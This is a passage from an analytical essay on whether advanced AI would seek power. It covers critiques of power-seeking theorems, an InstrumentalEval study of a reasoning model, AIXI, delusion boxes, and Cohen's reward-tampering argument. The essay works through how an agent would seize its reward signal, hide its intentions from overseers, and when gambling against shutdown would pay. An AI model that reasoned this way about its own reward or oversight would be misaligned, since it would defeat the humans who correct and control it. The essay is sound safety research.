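Thorstad argues that neither the informal case nor the theorems establish the strong form. The informal case is roughly that people will build AI systems whose goals differ from ours, that such systems would seize power, and that we should therefore expect attempts to seize power. Thorstad replies that almost any system's goals will differ a little from ours. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument works only for systems that give human disempowerment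 almost no weight, or that value something else enough to outweigh it.

Thorstad questions whether flawed training would produce such systems. Stuart Russell's example is an AI that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model available, and it refused on the right moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes.

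This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it does. METR's tests of o3 are a direct counterexample, since the model cheated even though it could identify that users did not want it to. Thorstad's argument about scale is stronger. He says that no known case of a model learning the wrong goal comes close to what the strong form requires, and o3's rigging of its own tests does not come close either.

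His objections to the theorems are more damaging. He first points out that Turner and colleagues did not prove the strong form. An agent's resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop it once it was trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why it would try. An agent that seeks power in the formal sense puts itself in a good position to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. This seems right, and Turner and colleagues concede most of it in their remark about other agents.

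Thorstad then asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If ten such states replace A in the small case, only three of the thirteen end states lie to the right, so with random rewards, going left is best ten times in thirteen. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland.

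This is unconvincing as a safety measure, because an agent that wants paperclips has no use for ten varieties of sheep-counting. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but he points out that it also weakens the original argument about shutdown. That argument relied on the number of states each option leaves open, and if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, we can infer little about its preferences from that number.

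Finally, he questions whether results about shuffled rewards apply to real agents. Suppose that he can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those values, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random, and training does not assign an AI's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems do not address how hard it is to design a reward function.

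The theorems show that the argument need not project human instincts onto machines, because an agent can have good reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. But counting reward functions can't establish how likely a trained system is to have such a reason.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we don't know. For the sake of argument, he treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires, although he thinks it fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. He assumes that the sampling favours no outcome over any other, and that knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

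In a single decision between two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, however the actions are described. This holds even if one of them is acquiring resources. For example, if all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to stockpile resources would only delay the milk.

A bias appears when Sia has three or more actions to choose from. Suppose that the strengths of her desires follow a bell curve. The value of an action with one certain result then varies as much as the value of that result. A coin toss between two results averages their values, which shrinks the spread by about 30%. The action with the wider spread is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the three actions have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. Sia is therefore biased towards actions that leave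 less to chance, which gives little reason to expect her to seek conquest. Gallow suggests that becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what her improved self would choose. Staying alive might also do so if she is very disruptive.

Decisions made in stages matter more here than one-off choices, because agents gather resources to be better placed later. Gallow finds two further biases in staged decisions, one towards keeping Sia's present desires and one towards actions that leave more choices open. At the fork, for example, three of Sia's four possible futures begin with a right turn. This second bias agrees with Turner and colleagues.

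Gallow denies that keeping options open is the same as seeking survival, resources or power, though they may coincide in a particular decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow also says that disempowering humans might itself close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources, all of which are among Bostrom's five goals. He concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

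Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that the timing and dominance of the convergent drives may be more constrained than the standard accounts suggest, according to Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*.

### An argument about one known goal

Gallow's results and Thorstad's complaint about shuffled rewards concern agents whose goals are unknown. Clark, who introduces his argument with Omohundro's chess robot, replies that an argument need not consider a distribution of goals. He considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and needs time to achieve it. If people can revoke the goal before then, the agent can expect to achieve less of it, and this follows from the goal itself. Clark concedes that he has shown only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, and so cannot predict what the agent will do.

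The reply works at least as well for reward. The signal premise states the reward-maximiser's goal, so there is no need to sample possible goals. The case for the greenhouse agent's second heater, for example, did not depend on any assumption about what most agents want. Because whether further resources would always bring further gains depends on that one objective, a survey of possible goals could not answer the question.

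Knowing the AI's goal also changes the force of an older model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model as a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, the agent decides how much of its resources to spend in each region, and its total utility is the sum of the utilities of all the regions. If the agent is indifferent to a region's condition, it loses no utility by draining that region, and it strictly prefers to do so if the resources would earn more utility elsewhere. Of all the formal results, this one comes closest to the claim that an AI would take the matter people depend on.

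Thorstad objects that models of this kind leave out moral understanding and motivation, so their conclusions may not apply to agents that have them. This is a good objection to a claim about AI systems in general, but a reward-maximiser lacks moral motivation by definition. It pursues one quantity, and human welfare matters to it only as far as that welfare affects the quantity. In the reward version of the argument, the lack of restraint therefore follows from the agency and signal premises, without needing convergence across many goals.

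The same holds for an objection in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He argues that even if survival helps with one of an agent's goals, it may conflict with others, such as respect for what people want, so we can't infer how the agent will behave until we know all its goals and their weights. This objection doesn't apply to an agent with a single goal, but if real systems turn out to have several, it becomes a reason to doubt the agency premise.

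If the argument is limited to reward, it gives no reason to think that "almost any" objective is dangerous. Gallow's point about billionaires also still applies, because an agent with a known goal has to weigh what it would gain from more resources against the losses and risks of taking them. A maximiser would take them only if doing so brought a net gain, though even a tiny one would be enough.

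### Tests on language models

Some researchers have looked for convergent goals in the behaviour of existing models. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The tested model responds in text, and a second model scores each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the relevant behaviour. The tested model's instrumental rate is the percentage of its responses that score 0.5 or more.

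Alparslan and colleagues used the test in October 2026 to find out whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released copies saved at many points in its training. The model learned first by imitating example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable solutions, such as mathematics and coding. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 saved versions. GPT-4o judged the responses, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored them again as a check. The table shows six of the versions.

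| Stage of training | Positives out of 76 | Instrumental rate | Tasks on which the two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% | 80.3% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

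The rate rose at first, then fell to less than half its starting value. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning started, and the peak at step 200 is only six tasks above the level just before it. The fall is better supported, since 13 tasks changed from positive to negative between the first version and the last, and 3 changed the other way. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

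However, Gemini seems to have marked nearly every response negative. That would explain why the last two columns add up to almost exactly 100% in most rows of the table. It would also explain why the average gap between the two judges' scores, 0.303 for the first version and 0.224 for the last, is identical to GPT-4o's own average scores. Alparslan and colleagues interpret the high agreement on the final model as a sign that its responses were easier to classify, but GPT-4o was probably marking fewer responses positive, which left less for Gemini to disagree with. The whole rise and fall may therefore depend on what GPT-4o counts as positive.

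The 1,024-token cap on responses is another possible weakness. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, the cap may have cut off some of their responses before they reached a plan.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest an explanation for the fall, if it is real: a reward for correct answers in mathematics gives a model little reason to preserve itself or gather resources. They caution that a model may have stopped expressing such plans without losing the tendency. Their result contrasts with the rise in specification gaming that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. The same kind of training may have quite different effects on exploiting a weak scorer and planning to evade shutdown.

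InstrumentalEval tests the resources premise only indirectly. Its categories include hacking and self-copying, which come close to acquiring resources, but none measures whether a model would gather more money, computing power or material than its task required. Some of its prompts also invite the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and is asked to include any steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

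## Why a reward-maximiser would pursue the reward signal itself

The signal premise is partly true by definition, since a reward-maximiser pursues reward rather than the result its designers meant to reward. The premise still needs an argument that such an agent would think it worth finding out whether it can get the reward without producing that result, and would discover that it can.

### AIXI, the formal reward-maximiser

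Theorists often approach the question through AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, long before he worked with Cohen. AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and this continues until the last cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole rule in one line:

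aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [ rₖ + … + rₘ ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a computer program that might describe the world. It runs on a universal computer U, takes AIXI's actions as input, and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI counts only the programs that fit everything it has seen so far, so it learns by dropping programs that made a wrong prediction. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

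The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. The sums average this total over everything that might happen, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. Because the sums and "max" steps alternate, AIXI plans to choose each later action based on what it will have seen by then, which gives it a reason to run experiments.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers have built approximations. One learned to play noughts and crosses and Pac-Man without being told the rules. The exact version is useful as a limiting case, a maximiser with unlimited computing power and almost no prior assumptions.

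Hutter at first thought that AIXI would probably not hack its own reward system. In 2012 he imagined it as the brain of a humanoid robot and said it likely wouldn't "take drugs", his term for such hacking, because the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small. He did list manipulating or threatening the teacher as a way for it to get more reward.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) points out that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably come to believe it. If there were then a way to take over the world and set the reward to its maximum, AIXI would find it and use it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with an example in which programmers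 press a button to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like. Controlling the button is a better strategy for getting reward than working out what the programmers want.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of software demonstrations, includes a small grid with one square that lets the agent alter its own sensors. Once it does, every reward becomes the largest number the software allows, about 10¹⁶, which is more than the agent could earn on the grid without altering them. This illustrates the definition of a reward-maximiser but tests little, because the developers built both the square and an agent designed to maximise reward.

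### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which ideal agents would deceive themselves if they could. They modelled their agents on AIXI and placed a device, which they called a delusion box, between the agent and the world. Everything the world sends to the agent passes through the box. The box changes nothing at first, but the agent can rewrite its program. It stands for any means by which an agent could control its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The candle under the greenhouse thermometer would be a crude delusion box.

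They considered four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, between 0 and 1 | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, judged by its observations | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence that it can easily predict |
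| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently, because its own program's output teaches it too little |

Ring and Orseau worked out a level of confidence that a delusion box exists above which the reward agent will use it. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.8 without the box will use it once it is about 83% sure that the box exists, if not sooner. For an agent that expects only 0.5, the threshold is about 67%.

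Only one of these agents pursues reward, so the problem isn't specific to reward. It can arise whenever an agent's objective is a function of what it observes and the agent can choose what it observes. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed defining the objective on the agent's model of its environment instead, which formalises Omohundro's advice to write goals in terms of the world. Hibbard also remarked that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau had been open about this, and mostly called their results "statements".

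Ring and Orseau next made the agents mortal by letting the environment overwrite their code. In a simplified case, the best policy for the reward agent is then the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The delusion box gives the reward agent maximum reward for as long as it survives, so it only has to work on surviving. They compared this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information about the world. It still receives that information because it has to fake only the reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, which blinds them. This weakens Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to abstain, since an agent that can still see danger coming would not necessarily die from deluding itself.

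The delusion-box argument applies only to an agent that already thinks a box probably exists. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to believe this, but did not explain why it would explore in that direction. Cohen and colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2022.

### The magic box and the sheet of paper

Suppose that a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that the magic removes the problem of measuring how good the world is, so that nobody can blame what follows on a badly chosen reward. He dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying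 the reward more carefully. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes ordinary reward hacking, which better specification can deal with, from wireheading, which calls for designs that prevent agents from gaining control of their reward signals.

The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, and at least two models fit its experience. The *distal model* is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal model* is that it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen took the terms from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about why a thought refers to a distant object rather than to the nearer signals that carry information about it.

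As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same and the two models make identical predictions. An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if its probability differs between them, so more experience of this kind can't favour either model. An agent that starts out 99% confident in the distal model will still be 99% confident after a million ordinary rewards.

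To separate the models, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera.

| | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The agent receives a 1 while the box displays 0.7, which refutes the distal model's claim that reward always equals the number on the box. The test had to come out this way because the box affects the reward only through the camera. An agent that allows for occasional errors can repeat the test a few times. If the distal model permits one misreading in a thousand, three such results turn odds of 99 to 1 in its favour into about ten million to one against it. The agent might not even need to arrange the test, since a smudge on the lens that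 turned a 3 into an 8 would provide the same sort of evidence.

This test leaves open whether the reward equals the number the camera sees, the number that the digit-reading program sends down a wire, or the number in a particular memory cell, because all three match in the test. Further experiments could distinguish between them, but each would move the agent's target closer to its own computer rather than back towards the box.

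The test refutes a claim about where reward comes from, which is what matters to a reward-maximiser. The agent may still know exactly what the box displays and what its designers wanted. An agent whose objective was the number on the box, along the lines Hibbard proposed, would treat the paper as a fault in its instruments, just as a gardener who saw the thermometer jump when somebody lit a candle under it wouldn't conclude that the greenhouse had become warmer.

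Cohen replies that an agent that has to learn new tasks as it goes must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and those observations always reach it by a physical route. His example is an assistant that learns to count hearing phrases such as "perfect, that's great" as success. It could earn the praise by doing good work or fake it by interfering with what its microphone picks up. This seems right about an agent that maximises the praise itself. But an assistant that treated praise as fallible evidence of whether it had been useful would have no reason to fake it, so the example depends on the assistant maximising its own feedback.

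*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives an earlier version of the argument, in which a human operator types the reward into a computer. The agent could model the reward as whatever number somebody enters at the keyboard or, more benignly, as a measure of how satisfied the operators are. If it were sure of the benign model, it would leave the keyboard alone, because seizing it would presumably not satisfy anyone, but if it were unsure, it would benefit from trying to seize the keyboard.

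### Four assumptions

Whether an agent would ever reach for the paper depends on four assumptions, which Cohen defends at length in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In outline, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
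3. It probably doesn't have a large built-in bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
4. According to both models, an experiment to tell them apart costs little.

Two further assumptions concern whether the agent could gain enough power to take control of its reward and keep it.

Cohen defends the first assumption with examples of tasks that an agent could not do well unless the assumption held. A program could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what had caused a patient's depression and what might relieve it. He also imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to work out what scores points, then spend the rest scoring them. The agent that ran past the coin in the goal misgeneralisation experiment made no such attempt to work out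 what was rewarded. Cohen thinks that failing to consider other explanations of the reward limits what an agent can achieve, and that more advanced agents will therefore test them.

Video games support part of Cohen's argument. An agent must form hypotheses about how to succeed in them, but in an ordinary game the useful hypotheses are all about the game, not the machine that runs it. Cohen answers that an agent that has found forming hypotheses effective in new settings would at least consider doing it elsewhere, and would find it effective there too. Some critics object to an earlier step in the argument, that a trained system needs to aim at reward at all.

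Cohen defends the second assumption by arguing that it is hard to act very competently while making poor decisions about what to find out. He doesn't regard the assumption as inevitable, because he and Hutter designed a theoretical agent that breaks it. That agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts. The benign model predicts a low reward for seizing the keyboard, so the agent never tries it. Cohen accepts that developers might also break the assumption by accident if they keep a system's behaviour close to an imitation of human behaviour, but he expects this approach to become much less useful as systems become more capable than people.

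The third assumption requires only that the agent not dismiss the proximal model in advance. Cohen argues that an agent with a job in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so it needs to add little to that understanding to consider that one particular camera determines its reward. He also expects developers to build advanced agents on top of ready-made models of the world, as they already do with pre-trained systems. An agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses, which would make it generally less capable. In The Conversation, he and Hutter describe the condition as a lack of "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world.

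He defends the fourth assumption by placing the burden of proof on anyone who says a test would be hard to run. They would have to show that none of the agent's possible actions provides an easy one, and people are badly placed to show this about an agent that searches those actions better than they do. The sheet of paper is itself a very easy test. However, an agent whose actions are very restricted, or that cares only about the near future, may have no test that is easy enough.

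Cohen has also estimated how likely each assumption is to fail for a given share of the extremely advanced agents that people might run without taking precautions. He deliberately chose figures favourable to human survival.

| Assumption | Chance that it fails for a sizeable share of agents | Chance that it fails for at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Rational planning | 40% (for at least 40% of agents) | 5% |
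| 3. No large bias | 25% (for at least 35% of agents) | 3% |
| 4. Cheap experiments | 30% (for at least 30% of agents) | 3% |

He gave only a 10% chance that the first assumption would fail in at least 5% of agents. These estimates are one person's judgements, and no experiment supports them. But they show that even the argument's main defender thinks many advanced agents might never run the test. He fears that some would, and that one might be enough to cause disaster.

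### What the test is worth

The last three assumptions concern one calculation, in which the agent compares the reward it would give up to run the test with the reward it might gain. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.8 a step and that control of the signal would raise this to 1. Running the test means giving up 1 unit of reward, and the agent cares equally about each of the next million steps. If the proximal model is right, control would bring an extra 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 units. An agent that gives the proximal model a prior probability of 1% can therefore expect to gain 2,000 units by giving up 1.

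| Prior probability of the proximal model | Steps the agent cares about | Expected gain | Is a test costing 1 unit worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | No |
| 1% | 5 | 0.01 | No |

In a similar example from the interview, Cohen said that an agent should not bother to test two hypotheses if it cares only about its next five rewards and considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other.

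With these numbers, the test is worthwhile if the prior probability of the proximal model multiplied by the number of steps is more than 5. An agent with a million steps ahead of it should run the test if its prior is above one in 200,000. If its prior is 1%, it should run the test if it cares about more than 500 steps. Discounting has the same effect as a shorter horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole future is worth about 100 undiscounted steps, so a 1% prior gives an expected gain of 0.2, which is too small to justify the test. A factor of 0.999 raises the gain to 2, which is enough.

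AIXI's way of weighting programs suggests how large a bias would have to be. A prior of one in 200,000 means that the proximal model takes between 17 and 18 more bits to describe than the distal one. Doubling the horizon makes up for only one more bit. Overcoming a 30-bit disadvantage, roughly a one-in-a-billion prior, would take a horizon of about five billion steps. The third assumption therefore matters most for an agent with a long but limited horizon. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody knows how to count these bits in a trained neural network.

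The calculation also depends on how much reward the agent already gets. If honest work gave 0.9999 a step, control would add only 0.0001 a step. At a 1% prior, the expected gain over a million steps would be 1 unit, exactly the amount the agent would lose by running the test.

A more serious omission is the risk of being caught. If the operators notice the paper and switch the agent off for good, it loses about 800,000 units of honest reward. A roughly 0.25% chance of this would cancel the expected gain of 2,000. The fourth assumption therefore requires a test that is unlikely to be noticed and sacrifices little reward. The figure of 2,000 also assumes that the agent would succeed in controlling the signal once it knew that this was worth doing.

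An agent that could not yet test or tamper safely might wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a smart agent that gains access to the memory location holding its reward to a grizzly bear that realises it can just take the fish. If people would shut the agent down for tampering, it has reason to hide its intentions until they can no longer do so. Good behaviour under supervision would then be poor evidence that an agent had no interest in the signal.

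### Agents that might never run the test

Cohen accepts that his argument fails for an agent that has only ever played chess and observed chessboards. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler account than one in which the agent is on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a game and a memory cell records the winner. The agent would therefore have an enormous bias against the second account, the proximal model. It would also struggle to test which account is right, because it would have to influence people or hardware by moving pawns. Programs such as AlphaGo are even further from the argument's premise, because their designers gave them the rules of the game, so they didn't need to learn from observation how their moves changed the board.

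An agent can be useful without leaving a small world of this kind. AlphaTensor, for example, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, and its results are useful outside that search. Cohen replies that people have to find such problems and set them up, and that a very advanced agent with a model of the real world could do this better than they can. He therefore expects developers to have little reason to confine their most advanced agents to toy worlds. His forecast about commercial incentives may be right, but builders could still choose to keep a very capable system in a small world, and that system would not satisfy the signal premise.

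In the interview, one of the hosts suggested training the agent to ignore the paper. The operators could occasionally cover the box themselves and press a button to tell the agent that the resulting reward is invalid. Cohen answered that the proximal model could change to "reward is the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which fits the new data as well as the distal model does. An agent that accepted this revised model would expect no reward while the button was down, so it would also have a reason to keep people away from the button.

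The exercise still has some effect, because each such exception makes the proximal model a little longer, and so lowers its prior, while leaving the distal model unchanged. Cohen thought that enough exceptions might stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all, and said he would like to see people study this. If the two models started with equal priors, the exceptions in the million-step example would have to add up to about 18 bits. Building the button into the agent as a sealed component doesn't obviously help. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that understands its situation will still be motivated to take control of the component.

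One exception is an agent that knows it has stopped seeing its rewards. It still tries to maximise the reward it would receive, but it can no longer learn anything from an experiment with paper, so it has no reason to run one. Cohen conceded that this case showed the 2022 paper had left out the assumption that a test is possible. He covered it by treating an impossible test as infinitely expensive, so that the case violates the fourth assumption.

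Such an agent keeps its confidence in each model and maximises the weighted average of the rewards they predict, rather than reverting to the distal model. Suppose it is 99% confident that its reward is the number on the box and 1% confident that its reward is the number the camera sees. If the box displays 0.8, its expected reward is 0.8 per step. Putting a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera raises this to 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.802, so the agent does this as well as trying to improve the world. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither aim can outweigh the other by offering unlimited reward. Cohen expects a sufficiently capable agent to come close to achieving both, and to use vast resources to protect the paper.

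This agent would be much better for people than one devoted entirely to its camera, but only because the magic box measures exactly what they want. If an ordinary, flawed measure replaced the box, both halves of the average could be harmful. Cohen also doubts that many developers would choose an agent that can't keep learning about its goal, since he expects continued learning to be extremely useful. A language model that receives no further rewards after its release is in a similar position, if it pursues reward at all.

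## Why there is always a use for more matter and energy

According to the resources premise, an agent that controls its own reward signal would still have a use for more matter and energy, even if its reward can't go above 1. This is because it maximises its *expected* reward, which is an average over everything that might happen, including futures in which it loses the signal. As long as those futures have any probability, the average stays below 1, and anything that makes them less likely raises it. For example, a greenhouse agent that has received a 1 every hour for ten years could still lose the next one to a flood, so it has a use for a flood wall, and then for a pump in case the wall leaks.

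Cohen defended this view in his interview with Hear This Idea. One host suggested that the agent could seal itself in with its camera and some sheets of paper, which would be bad for its owners but far short of taking over the world. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. The host thought there must be some trade-off between defending against a comet and the resources that would take. Cohen replied that people intuitively think using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent that just picks actions to maximise reward. The agent will take any action that cuts its risk of losing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million.

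Designers could try to give the agent a reason to use less energy by subtracting a penalty for energy use from its reward. Under the signal premise, this wouldn't help for long, because an agent that controls the whole reward signal can leave the penalty out.

### How much risk extra security is worth

How much the agent gains from extra security depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and at each step has a chance h of losing its reward for good. Its expected return V is then 1 now plus, if the reward survives, the same return again one step later. In symbols, V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, where γ is the discount factor, and so

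V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the return is 1/h. Cutting h from one in a million to one in ten million therefore multiplies the return by ten. If each step is an hour, the agent can expect its reward to last about 1,140 years instead of 114. With γ at 0.99, the same cut raises the return only from 99.990 to 99.999, and even perfect security could not raise it above 100.

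Suppose that the agent can get this improvement only by making a bid for resources, and that a failed bid leaves it with nothing. The bid is worth making if the better return, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the return the agent already expects.

| Discount factor | Return when h is one in a million | Return when h is one in ten million | Largest risk of losing everything that the bid can justify |
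|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.990 | 99.999 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.9999 | 9,901 | 9,990 | About 1 in 110 |
| 0.999999 | 500,000 | 909,000 | 45% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 90% |

An agent that doesn't discount future rewards and one with a discount factor of 0.99 would both take the extra security if they risked nothing by doing so. But the undiscounted agent would go to war for it even at very poor odds, while the other would fight only if it was almost certain to win.

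An agent also has much more reason to gamble if it is already under threat. If people are likely to switch it off within a year or so, h might be one in 10,000 an hour. The undiscounted agent would then accept a 99% risk to make a bid that would bring h down to one in a million, and even the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would accept a risk of about 1%.

On Cohen's own figures, the agent is already almost certain of a million years of maximal reward. It would therefore gain less than a millionth of its return from the comet defence, and it should refuse any plan with more than about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of losing everything. It would always have some reason to acquire more resources, but it would act on that reason only if doing so were almost perfectly safe. The resources premise therefore depends on the capability premise more than its wording suggests, because the agent would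 have to be almost certain to beat us, not just likely to.

The formula also doesn't specify how much a given amount of matter would lower h. If h were inversely proportional to the resources the agent spent on defence, an undiscounted agent would double its return every time it doubled those resources. But some risks may remain however much matter the agent uses. If those risks came to one in ten million per step, the undiscounted return could never exceed ten million, and each extra tonne of matter would add less than the one before.

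Expansion could even make things worse, because a larger installation has more parts that can fail and a longer perimeter to watch. Cohen himself says that an agent nearly certain of maximal reward has reason to avoid doing anything that has never been done before, such as taking apart its own computer, in case something goes wrong. He meant this as a reason for the agent not to tinker with its own workings, but it would apply just as well to a comet defence that nobody had ever built. The claim that more *always* helps is therefore partly a claim about engineering, and it could be false at some size. But the argument for catastrophe only requires it to be true until the agent has taken what people need to live.

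An agent that cares about the whole of an endless future has a further reason to keep acquiring matter and energy. If h stays the same, however small it is, the agent will eventually lose its reward. To have any chance of keeping the reward forever, it must make h shrink towards zero fast enough. For example, if h starts at one in a million per hour and halves every century, the chance of never losing the reward is about 17%. The agent probably couldn't keep halving h with a fixed stock of equipment.

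### Rewards without an upper limit

If reward has no cap, the agent can also use matter to make its reward larger. Suppose it stores its reward as a binary number and can add memory whenever it likes. Each extra bit doubles the largest reward it can give itself. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of adding 20 bits would then be slightly better than doing nothing, even if the agent would otherwise be destroyed, because 2²⁰ is a little over a million. Discounting does little to prevent such gambles. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives a thousand steps late loses more than 99.99% of its value, but 15 extra bits more than make up for the loss.

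An agent with an uncapped reward might take such a gamble no matter how secure it already was. If the reward were capped, the agent would refuse once it was almost certain of full reward for as far ahead as it cared about, because it would have almost nothing left to gain. Until then, it too might accept terrible odds, as the undiscounted agent in the table above does. A cap also does not protect people from a patient agent that waits until it is sure to win.

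Uncapped rewards are probably rare. The agent's reward in the *AIXIjs* demonstration had to stop at about 10¹⁶ because JavaScript can't reliably represent larger whole numbers, and other number formats also have limits. An agent could try to switch its reward to a format with a higher limit, but whether it would treat the result as the same reward depends on what it has learned about where its reward comes from. Cohen and Hutter set the magic box's range at 0 to 1, so their argument does not rely on unlimited rewards.

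Even if each reward is capped, an AI can increase its total by collecting more rewards. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that an AI that has hacked its own reward, though it might not sound dangerous, might do best by surviving for a long time or by running many copies of itself at high speed. Speed helps because the risk of a comet strike or power cut depends on how much time passes, not on how many steps the agent runs. If that risk is one in a million per hour, running a thousand steps an hour instead of one cuts the risk per step to one in a billion and raises the agent's undiscounted return a thousandfold. The extra computing takes chips and electricity. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, however, running faster gains the agent almost nothing. Copies are useful as spares, and they also multiply the return if the agent counts their rewards as its own.

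### A model of stripped regions

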